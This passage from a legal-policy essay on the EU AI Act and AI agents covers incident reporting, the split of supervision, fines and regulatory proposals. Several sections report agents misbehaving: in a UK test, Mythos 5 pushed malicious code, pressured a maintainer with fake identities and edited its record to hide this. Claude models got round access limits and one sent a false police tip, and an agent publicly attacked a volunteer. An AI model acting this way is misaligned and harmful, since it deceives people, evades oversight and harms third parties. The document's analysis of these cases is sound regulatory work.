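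The periods are almost the same length but start at different times. A's period under the Code begins when A learns that its model was involved. If B's agent leaks the database on 1 March and A first reads about it in a newspaper on 20 April, A has until 5 May. Under Article 73, the period can start as soon as C knows of the incident.

A also has to look for incidents itself. Signatories search sources such as media reports, social media and incident databases, but these sources will reveal a spectacular failure more easily than a leak that C would rather keep quiet.

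While an incident remains unresolved, A updates the AI Office at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the resolution, A sends a final report that includes an analysis of the causes. To do this analysis, A needs the text the model received and the replies it gave. If B runs a downloaded copy of the model, A has to ask B for these records.

### Reports about high-risk systems

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. This authority is the national body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. If the deployer (the organisation using the system) discovers the incident, Article 26 requires it to tell the provider immediately and then the authority.

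B must also investigate. Before it informs the authority, it must not change the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. B can preserve its prompt, its logs and the agent's memory, but it has less control over the model. If A withdraws the version of the model the agent used in the meantime, anyone outside A may be unable to repeat the failure.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73. In practice, incident reports about recruiting agents will therefore begin in December 2027.

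A will report incidents involving its own recruiting agent to the AI Office. The new Article 75(1a) requires the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision to report there instead of to a national authority, with the same deadlines. The AI Office then promptly informs the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. Suppose A is based in Dublin and its agent leaks the data of an employer in Lyon. The AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not mention the French authority, which supervises the employer. The French authority would have to rely on the employer's own report or on informal contact.

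Neither route covers B's coding agent, since it is generally not high-risk. If the agent shut down a hospital's servers, A would have to report the incident once it knew its model was involved, but B would have no such duty under Article 73. The hospital might have to report the failure under cybersecurity law, but that report would not normally go to A.

### The British test in July

Two events in 2026 show how difficult these definitions can be to apply. In July, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

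In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to persuade other people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious files. In another run, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

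AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. In some runs it had also misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly treated it as impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions. On 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all runs within an hour.

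Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions and that these affected real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Both findings can be true, because a maintainer who has to argue with invented people loses time but does not suffer any of the harms in Article 3(49). The test was therefore probably not a serious incident under the Act.

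The Code probably would not have required a report either. Its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks that lead to a serious breach, and this attack failed. The Code treats near misses mainly as background to a reported incident and as a possible reason to reopen a model's risk assessment. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, would therefore have had to consider whether its case for releasing the model still held, even if it did not have to report the incident.

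If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had spread to computers in the Union, Anthropic would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the code had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid.

An incident report would also have had to explain the cause. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulated copies of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other providers behaved similarly.

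These findings make it hard to blame only the test setup. The open internet connection gave the model an opportunity, but the model's behaviour was also a problem, and its provider is in the best position to correct it. The institute also accepts responsibility for the setup, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected (AISI, 2026).

### Whether Union law covered the test

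The Act can apply to events outside the Union, but each of the possible links to AISI's test is uncertain.

Article 55 applies to Anthropic if it placed Mythos 5 on the Union market. AISI tested a version without the filters, which was not on sale anywhere. But Anthropic described Mythos 5 in the same system card as Fable 5, which it sells with safeguards. If both come from the same pre-training run, they would count as one model under the Commission's guidelines, and offering Fable 5 in the Union would count as placing Mythos 5 on the market.

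Even then, it is unclear whether A-type companies must report incidents outside the Union. Point (c) contains no geographical limit, and a weakness found in a London laboratory also exists in the copies that customers use in Paris. But Article 55 is about risks to the Union, and it would be odd if a company had to tell the AI Office within days about a failure with no connection to the Union.

AISI itself might come under the Act because of its agent's output. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use their system's output there. A programmer in Berlin could have downloaded the malicious code. But the paper also quotes Commission guidelines on the transparency rules, under which "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not be enough by itself for the Act to apply. AISI had not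 authorised any of this, so it has a good argument that the Act did not apply to it.

If Anthropic learned of the attack on the day AISI discovered it, a five-day deadline would have ended on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Claude's actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a second group of events. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic informed those agencies and the White House, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

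IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen somebody who matched a description. A false tip could cause serious harm if it led police to arrest an innocent person, but without such a consequence it is not a serious incident under Article 3(49).

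Here Anthropic, the company with the duties under Article 55, was also running the agents, so it did not depend on a customer for information. But Article 55 covers Haiku 4.5 only if it is a systemic-risk model, which is less certain for a model from Anthropic's smallest line than for Mythos 5. If some of the other models were not yet on the market, Anthropic could also invoke Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release.

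That exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act's definition of such testing refers to trials of a system for its intended purpose, in which the provider gathers data on whether the system complies. Anthropic did not set out to test a product for submitting police tips. On a narrow reading, the exemption would therefore still apply when a laboratory test reaches the outside world by accident, as when an agent submits a form to a real police department.

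The location of the other websites also matters, but outsiders cannot tell whether any were European because Anthropic did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. For the websites run by US agencies, it is hard to see which Union rules on fundamental rights Claude could have breached.

Both events probably fall below the threshold for a report, although each revealed something about how a widely used kind of model behaves. Even without an incident report, the AI Office can use Article 91 to request any information it needs to assess whether a model provider is complying with the Act, and it could have used the companies' public accounts as a starting point.

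### Who supervises which company

Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the model rules, and the Commission delegates the work to its AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise the model in A's recruiting agent, while a national authority would supervise the software around it.

The amended Article 75(1) makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for supervising a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both. The office gained this responsibility on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

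National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include systems related to the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. National authorities also supervise certain systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions. Recruitment is not among these exceptions, so the AI Office supervises A's agent.

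The office also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the model. It supervises deployers only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the same group as the provider.

| Subject of supervision | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A's model, in either agent | AI Office | The Commission alone enforces the model rules |
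| A's recruiting agent | AI Office | A developed both the model and the system |
| C's use of A's agent | National authority | C does not belong to A's group |
| A's use of its own agent to hire staff | AI Office | A is both provider and deployer |
| B's recruiting agent | National authority | The model comes from another company |
| C's use of B's agent | National authority | C is an independent deployer |
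| B's agent as part of a very large online platform | AI Office for B | The platform brings the system under the office |

If C tells its recruiters to read only the top five names from A's agent, the national authority can examine whether C took away the recruiters' ability to oversee the agent, and the AI Office can examine whether A should have foreseen this and warned against it in the instructions for use. Each authority may find that the company supervised by the other was mainly at fault.

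The two authorities instead split supervision of B's agent. If a hidden instruction makes the agent leak C's database, the national authority can ask why B gave the agent so much access, but only the AI Office can investigate why A's model followed the instruction.

A deployer that changes how it uses a system can also change who supervises it. If C turns A's general office assistant into a recruiting tool and so becomes its provider, a national authority would presumably take over from the AI Office, because C did not develop the model.

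Article 75(1) is less clear about an agent that combines several models. If A's agent sends hard questions to A's own model and easy ones to a competitor's, the agent is based only partly on a model from its own provider, so A could argue for either supervisor. The amendment's purpose, which the preamble describes as greater coherence, suggests that the AI Office should be responsible at least when A's own model performs most of the agent's work.

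### Cooperation between authorities

A national authority that suspects a problem with A's agent can ask the AI Office to look into it. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the rules at issue, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The office has up to four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't, and the agent may be ranking thousands of applicants a day in the meantime.

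The AI Office in turn depends on national authorities, which can carry out inspections in their own countries on its behalf and must help if a company obstructs its officials. Before the office takes A's agent off a national market, it must notify the authority responsible for that market.

For B's agent, information flows mostly from the AI Office to the national authority. If the authority cannot finish its investigation because it cannot obtain information about A's model, Article 75(3) allows it to ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The authority could use such a request to find out whether A knew that its model obeyed hidden instructions, but it cannot order A to retrain the model.

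If B sells its agent in ten countries, ten national authorities could each form a view on whether the agent is accurate enough, while A's competing agent has one supervisor. Authorities coordinate through the AI Board and the general rules on product safety, but this takes time.

### Who can complain

Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) that a model provider has broken the rules. B would have to describe the facts, identify the provisions and explain why it thinks A infringed them. It may also add any other information it considers relevant. For example, if A refused to reveal how often its model obeys hidden instructions, B could run a few hundred attacks itself and attach the results. B's complaint does not carry the four-month deadline for an answer that applies to a request from a national authority.

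C and the candidates do not have this right, because they are not downstream providers. Under Article 85, however, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The AI Office has that role for A's agent. A rejected welder could complain to the office about the agent but has no formal right under Article 89 to complain about the model inside it. In practice, the same officials might read both kinds of complaint, and they can investigate the model on their own initiative.

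### Powers and fines

The AI Office has different powers over A's model and A's agent, even though both are part of the same product.

| | A's model | A's recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Documents and further information under Article 91 | Documents and information under Article 75a |
| Technical access | Evaluation of the model through an API or other means, including source code, under Article 92 | Access to the system and explanations of how it works |
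| Inspections | No express power in Articles 91 to 93 | Officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff |
| Corrective measures | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 | Orders to comply, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Highest fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Highest fine for misleading information | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |
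| Daily penalty payments | None in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

A provider whose system breaks one of the bans in Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. To fine a model provider under Article 101, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The daily payments are meant to make a company cooperate. Suppose A has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion a year, or about €27.4 million a day. The maximum one-off fine for most breaches would be €300 million. If A refused to let officials inspect its offices, it could owe up to €1.37 million a day, and the total could exceed €300 million after about seven months.

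The AI Office's stronger powers over systems could also help it investigate models. While inspecting A's premises in a case about the recruiting agent, officials might find test results showing that A knew about a dangerous weakness in the model. Article 75a(8) limits the use of such information to the purposes of "this Regulation", meaning the AI Act as a whole, so the office could apparently use it in a case under Article 55. A could object that Articles 91 to 93 do not provide the power the office used to obtain this evidence about the model. That objection would be strongest if the office had opened the case about the agent only to get inside the building.

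National authorities can also inspect and fine, but the details depend partly on national law. The AI Office can fine A for breaching any applicable provision of the Act in connection with its agent, including provisions missing from the Act's general list of fines. The penalty for a similar breach by B might depend on the member state.

A fine would usually come late in the process. The office must first present its preliminary findings, and it may hold a structured dialogue with the company. A can also offer commitments, such as requiring human approval for every rejection by its recruiting agent. The office can make these commitments binding and close the case, then reopen it if A breaks them.

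### Enforcement since August 2026

For model duties, the AI Office began with formal information requests in August. These let it compare providers' practices before deciding where to investigate further.

The bans and the transparency rules are the main system rules it can enforce so far. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start adding machine-detectable marks to AI-generated content. Slaughter and May note that Anthropic has announced a technique for marking text this way, which suggests that the rules are already affecting products.

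The same law firm warns that the number of models above the computing threshold could make enforcement difficult. The AI Office's new responsibility for systems adds to its workload. A model provider may sell a chat assistant, a coding agent and a dozen specialised products, all of which come under the AI Office unless an exception applies.

The Digital Omnibus requires the Union to give the office adequate resources, and its preamble mentions a sufficient number of permanent staff with in-depth expertise. But it doesn't set a number of posts or a budget, and the duty is subject to the annual budget negotiations. The office can recover the cost of supervision from a company that has broken the rules, but not the cost of routine checks that find companies in compliance. The office can also appoint outside experts or borrow staff from national authorities that agree to lend them.

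The AI Office is using the European Commission's call for tenders on AI safety to find contractors to test agents. The contractors will need to draw out the agents' abilities while keeping the agents under control. After the July incident, AISI decided to restrict internet access in its cyber tests and monitor runs live so that it can block actions outside the exercise. The AI Office and its contractors will face the same choice between realism and safety, because cutting an agent off from the internet entirely may make them miss the behaviour they are looking for, while leaving the connection open could cause an incident.

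## Whether to regulate the model, the agent or the company

The Act may not require any company to test B's coding agent, even if it turns out to be good at breaking into networks, because it falls outside the high-risk class. Writers who want to close gaps like this disagree about who should have the missing duties. Some would place more duties on A as the model's provider. Others would regulate the companies that assemble and run agents, the places where agents act, or A's business as a whole.

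Harm from several interacting agents is hard for all of these proposals to address, because it can arise even when every model and agent works as intended.

### A harm without a faulty agent

Suppose 10,000 welders are looking for work and 500 employers each offer five interviews. That makes 2,500 interviews, or 0.25 per welder. If each welder applies to ten employers, each employer receives an average of 200 applications.

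The welders then get agents, which double the number of applications whenever their users have had too few interviews. If only one agent did this, it would roughly double its user's chances. When they all do it, the average stays at 0.25 because there are still only 2,500 interviews, so the agents double the number again. After five rounds, each welder has applied to 320 employers, and each employer has 6,400 applications. To handle this volume, the employers' agents reject every CV that lacks an exact phrase, including those of some good welders who phrased it differently.

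*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief by Nugteren for the Canadian research institute Mila, distinguishes three kinds of harm between agents. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with competing goals harm each other or third parties, as in the welders' case. In collusion, agents work together against consumers, competitors or the public. Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft AI, is mainly concerned with agents from different companies, because no single company can see the whole interaction.

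The brief's best precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which one large sell order set off a chain reaction among automated trading programs. The market temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, even though no single program malfunctioned. But according to the US regulators' report, the program behind the order sold in proportion to trading volume, without regard to price. Testing that program in a falling market might have shown that its design was dangerous.

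The brief's second example, the study in which an advanced model and a weaker one together completed harmful tasks, is less convincing. It provides evidence about deliberate misuse, but little evidence about agents that cause harm in their ordinary dealings with each other.

### More duties for the model provider

Only a few companies make the most advanced models, and they have the most expertise. If one of them trains its model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, every agent built on that model benefits. Enforcing rules against individual application developers might also miss the firms with the most influence over the technology, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a game-theoretic study of companies that develop general-purpose models and companies that adapt them.

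The Future Society, a non-profit, takes a related position in a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the report, Staes-Polet (2025) described how the Act's model rules and system rules work together. The model rules still apply even if an agent is not high-risk.

The Future Society would divide the work according to what each company knows. A would map the general ways its model could cause harm, and companies further along the chain would deal with more specific scenarios. A deployer such as C might only have to fill in a form. But Staes-Polet emphasised that model providers have a particular responsibility because of their resources and technical expertise.

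One objection is that B's scaffold can add risks that A never sees. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) cites the concern in the Future Society's own report that regulating a model but not its scaffold may leave a gap. The gap is wider if B uses a smaller model that Article 55 does not cover.

They also give the best reply, which is that an agent typically directs its model's capabilities without creating fundamentally new ones. On this view, A should foresee what its model could do, even when the model directs many other agents. This is convincing for a capability like hacking, if A tests the model with enough tools and computing time, but less convincing for harm that comes mostly from careless permissions.

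For the welders, A could simulate a job market filled with copies of its model. This would be better than the tests for collusion and miscoordination in the Code of Practice, which, as Nugteren points out, measure the tendencies of one model at a time. But many agents in the real market would run on other companies' models. It is also unclear what A should do about a bad result. If A's model refused to send more than twenty applications, welders would have a reason to switch to an agent that sent three hundred.

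### Duties where agents are coordinated

In large tasks, one agent, called an orchestrator, often directs several others. B might sell a recruiting product in which one agent searches for candidates, a second ranks them and a third writes e-mails. The orchestrator divides up the task, passes information between the other agents, settles disagreements and decides when to ask a person. Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight must shift towards the orchestrator. An orchestrator can spread a mistake further than a single agent can, because it directs all the others.

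They consider a new chapter of the Act for "GPAI agents", meaning agents general enough to serve as a base for many products. Their examples include an agent that evaluates people for jobs, university places and medical treatment, and a coding agent that installs security updates on computers worldwide. The company that assembled such an agent would have duties similar to those in Articles 53 and 55, adapted to the agent's tools and autonomy. Company B would then have to assess its coding agent even if it used Company E's model, which is below the systemic-risk threshold.

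Despite this, Hacker and Holweg see no urgent need for reform. They expect the model rules to cover most of the risk and worry about the cost to small firms. They also rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS 2 (the EU's cybersecurity law for important organisations) and civil liability. In their view, a base agent independent enough of its model to need its own rules is still "more theoretical than empirically grounded".

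What they actually propose for the AI Act is more modest:

| Company | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| A deployer that uses an autonomous agent for a high-risk purpose, such as C | Review the agent at minimum intervals, under a protocol that defines what to check, and document the results |
| A deployer that turns a general agent to a use covered by product safety law | Take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, even if the agent's maker never intended that use |
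| A model provider, such as A | Cooperate with a deployer that has become a provider |

Hacker and Holweg's second proposal would apply, for example, to a doctor who uses a general chatbot for diagnosis. Under EU medical device law, software is a medical device only if its maker states a medical purpose, which the maker of a general chatbot does not. The proposal would still have the AI Act treat the doctor as the provider of a high-risk system. This would protect patients, but the doctor could hardly document how somebody else trained the model, so Hacker and Holweg also propose the third change.

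The Digital Omnibus has since moved partway towards the third proposal by naming AI models in the rule on written agreements with suppliers, but the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) still does not apply to A as a model provider.

The argument begins with orchestrators, but none of the three changes is specific to them. The review protocol would also do little for the welders, because no orchestrator directs the whole market. C might notice in a review that its agent was rejecting good candidates and drop the exact phrase, but C would still receive 6,400 applications.

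Hacker and Holweg's proposals for contract law deal more directly with agents that meet in a market. Each agent could carry a machine-readable statement of what it is authorised to agree to. C could authorise its agent to arrange interviews but not to promise a salary, and a candidate's agent could check this before relying on an offer. A statutory list would also bar agents from some transactions, such as those above €1 million, or require stronger safeguards for them. These measures would prevent some costly mistakes, but they would not stop agents from sending too many applications, because doing so does not exceed anyone's authority.

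### The surroundings in which an agent acts

Gardhouse and colleagues, including Oueslati, are more critical of the Act than the Future Society's report was. They call the Act's approach "artifact-centric" because its rules apply to a technical object, either a model or a system, and depend on someone being able to identify that object's risks and attribute them to a particular company. But an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and environment, all of which can change after it goes on sale, so the risks can rise without the company's duties increasing.

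In a March 2023 study, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the final text of the Act, so the share may be different now.

Their second criticism concerns what they call the "many-hands problem", in which several companies each control or know about part of an agent and none is responsible for the whole. For example, Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a February 2026 incident in which an agent using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, offered a contribution to a software project. When a volunteer rejected it, the agent wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. The model's provider, OpenClaw's programmers, and whoever ran the agent and gave it a way to publish may all have contributed to the result.

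One solution is to make a single company responsible. The European think tank interface compares agents with automated vehicles in the United Kingdom, where the law requires a designated company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. A similar rule for agents would give the volunteer somebody to hold responsible. However, a car company controls most of what goes into its car, while users of an agent program can choose the model and connect almost any tool.

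Gardhouse and colleagues recommend looking at the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent that shape its behaviour, and making more use of the laws that already govern them, such as contract law, tort law and financial regulation. B and C would need technical means to monitor and override the agent, because documents from A are not enough. The AI Office, or another central body, would pool the information that companies already report under the Act. It would also need to follow agents after release, since companies submit most reports before a product goes on sale. A committee of the computing society ACM also calls for continuous oversight (ACM, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025).

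A company needs to know which rules apply before it sells a product, and "the environment" has no provider that a regulator can contact. Gardhouse and colleagues leave the details of contract, tort and financial law to future work. Continuous oversight would also take a lot of staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 employees for all its tasks in late 2025, while METR, which works almost entirely on the risks of agents, had 30.

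But rules for an environment can be simple. During the Flash Crash, futures prices began to recover after the exchange's automatic controls paused trading for five seconds, although many shares took longer. The exchange did not have to work out which program was at fault. A job board could limit each welder to twenty applications a week, which would slow the spiral without anyone having to inspect an agent.

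This limit is probably the most effective remedy for the welders. But a job board that uses no AI is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the AI Act provides no basis for requiring it. The board might not introduce the limit voluntarily if it earned money from every application.

### The company as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. The main attraction of this approach is that it can address dangers that come from how a company behaves, whichever model is involved. A developer might guard its computers badly, or let unreleased agents work on its own research with little supervision. A regulator with authority over the whole company could deal with both problems without first deciding where the model ends or whether it is on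 the market.

The law then needs a way to decide which companies to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar et al., 2025) considers thresholds based on the developer, costs, the model and its impact. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines two of these. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 is only partly entity-based, since it doesn't cover a rich company without such a model.

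| | SB 53 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Developers above the computing threshold, with most duties only for those above the revenue threshold | Any provider of a systemic-risk model, whatever its size |
| Main requirement | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks |
| Use inside the company | Expressly covered | Disputed |

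By August 2026, three US states had passed laws requiring such frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an American policy group. The laws' main weakness is that each company writes its own framework. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* objects that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

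A company-wide law could avoid this by setting a standard for the result, as Article 55 does when it requires a provider to reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to have a safety framework and assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, though these company-wide duties arise only because the company has a systemic-risk model.

A different objection, from Gardhouse and colleagues, is that rules for large developers may miss capable agents from small companies. Many small companies rent their models from large ones, so the rules would still reach their agents indirectly. But the rules would not reach B's agent if B ran it on weights that a small developer had published.

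SB 53 would not help the welders, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A broader law could require A to study how all its models and products together affect the job market. A has usage data that no laboratory test can provide, but that data would cover only agents that run on its own models.

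### Who would have to act

| Approach | Who would have a duty to the welders | Likely duty | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A and other providers of systemic-risk models | Simulate a market with many agents before release | Agents on smaller models |
| Coordinating layer | Mainly C, under Hacker and Holweg's proposals | Review whom the agent rejects | The flood of applications |
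| Surroundings | The job board | Limit applications | Applications sent directly to employers |
| Company | Large developers such as A | Monitor the effects of all their products | Agents on other companies' models |

Where a duty should fall depends on the harm. If agents can break into networks because their model is good at hacking, the model's provider is best placed to discover this and act on it. If many agents overwhelm a job market through actions that are each harmless, a better model may not help. The Act already has strong rules for the first kind of harm, so new duties for the companies that build agents, and for the places where agents interact, would probably achieve more than further duties for model providers.

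### What guidance can change

Some of these proposals do not need a new law.

| Change | Route |
|---|---|
| Explain which agents a model provider should foresee | AI Office guidance |
| Test systemic-risk models in groups of agents | Revised Code of Practice, for signatories |
| Define human oversight for high-risk agents | Harmonised standards |
| Coordinate investigations that involve several companies | Commission or AI Office guidance |
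| Add high-risk uses within the areas of Annex III | Delegated act of the Commission |
| Make very autonomous agents high-risk in any area | New legislation |
| Create duties for "GPAI agents" | New legislation |
| Extend Article 25(2) to model providers | New legislation |
| Apply duties because of a company's size or spending | New legislation |
| Require job boards to limit applications | New legislation, unless the boards do it themselves |

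Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain what model providers must do about foreseeable agents, loss of control, and harm that arises only when agents interact. For the last of these, Nugteren suggests that A would document how its model behaves under competition and cooperation, and state where it has not tested several agents together. B and C would do most of the testing in their own settings, because they know what the agent will encounter there. They could not test every combination, but they could test typical situations, such as conflicting instructions or another agent with opposite goals.

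Nugteren also proposes standards for verifiable agent identifiers and shared logging, so that investigators can reconstruct incidents. These would show which agents took part, but finding the cause could still be difficult. In a 2025 study that the brief cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of them.

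The Commission has less freedom with two of the brief's other ideas. One is to add agents to Annex III once they pass a threshold of autonomy or capability, taking into account whether they act unprompted and how sensitive their tools are. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses only within the areas Annex III already lists. It might be able to add agents that apply for jobs, because employment is on the list, but not coding agents in general.

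The other proposal is to "clarify" that people must be told when several agents have contributed to an output. Article 50 does not refer to the number of agents involved, so guidance alone probably could not create that duty.

New legislation seems unlikely soon. The Union has just amended the Act to simplify it, and Hacker and Holweg doubt that a new category for agents is politically feasible now. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, advises policymakers to gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules. They could do this in sandboxes, for instance, where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Nugteren also favours pilots, but warns that networks of agents may be harder to govern once they are widely used.

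A pilot for the welders would need one job board, a few employers and agents from several companies. The regulator could compare a week with a limit of twenty applications to a week without the limit. If it ran the pilot before the high-risk rules for recruitment begin in December 2027, B and C could use the results when they prepare their risk management and oversight.
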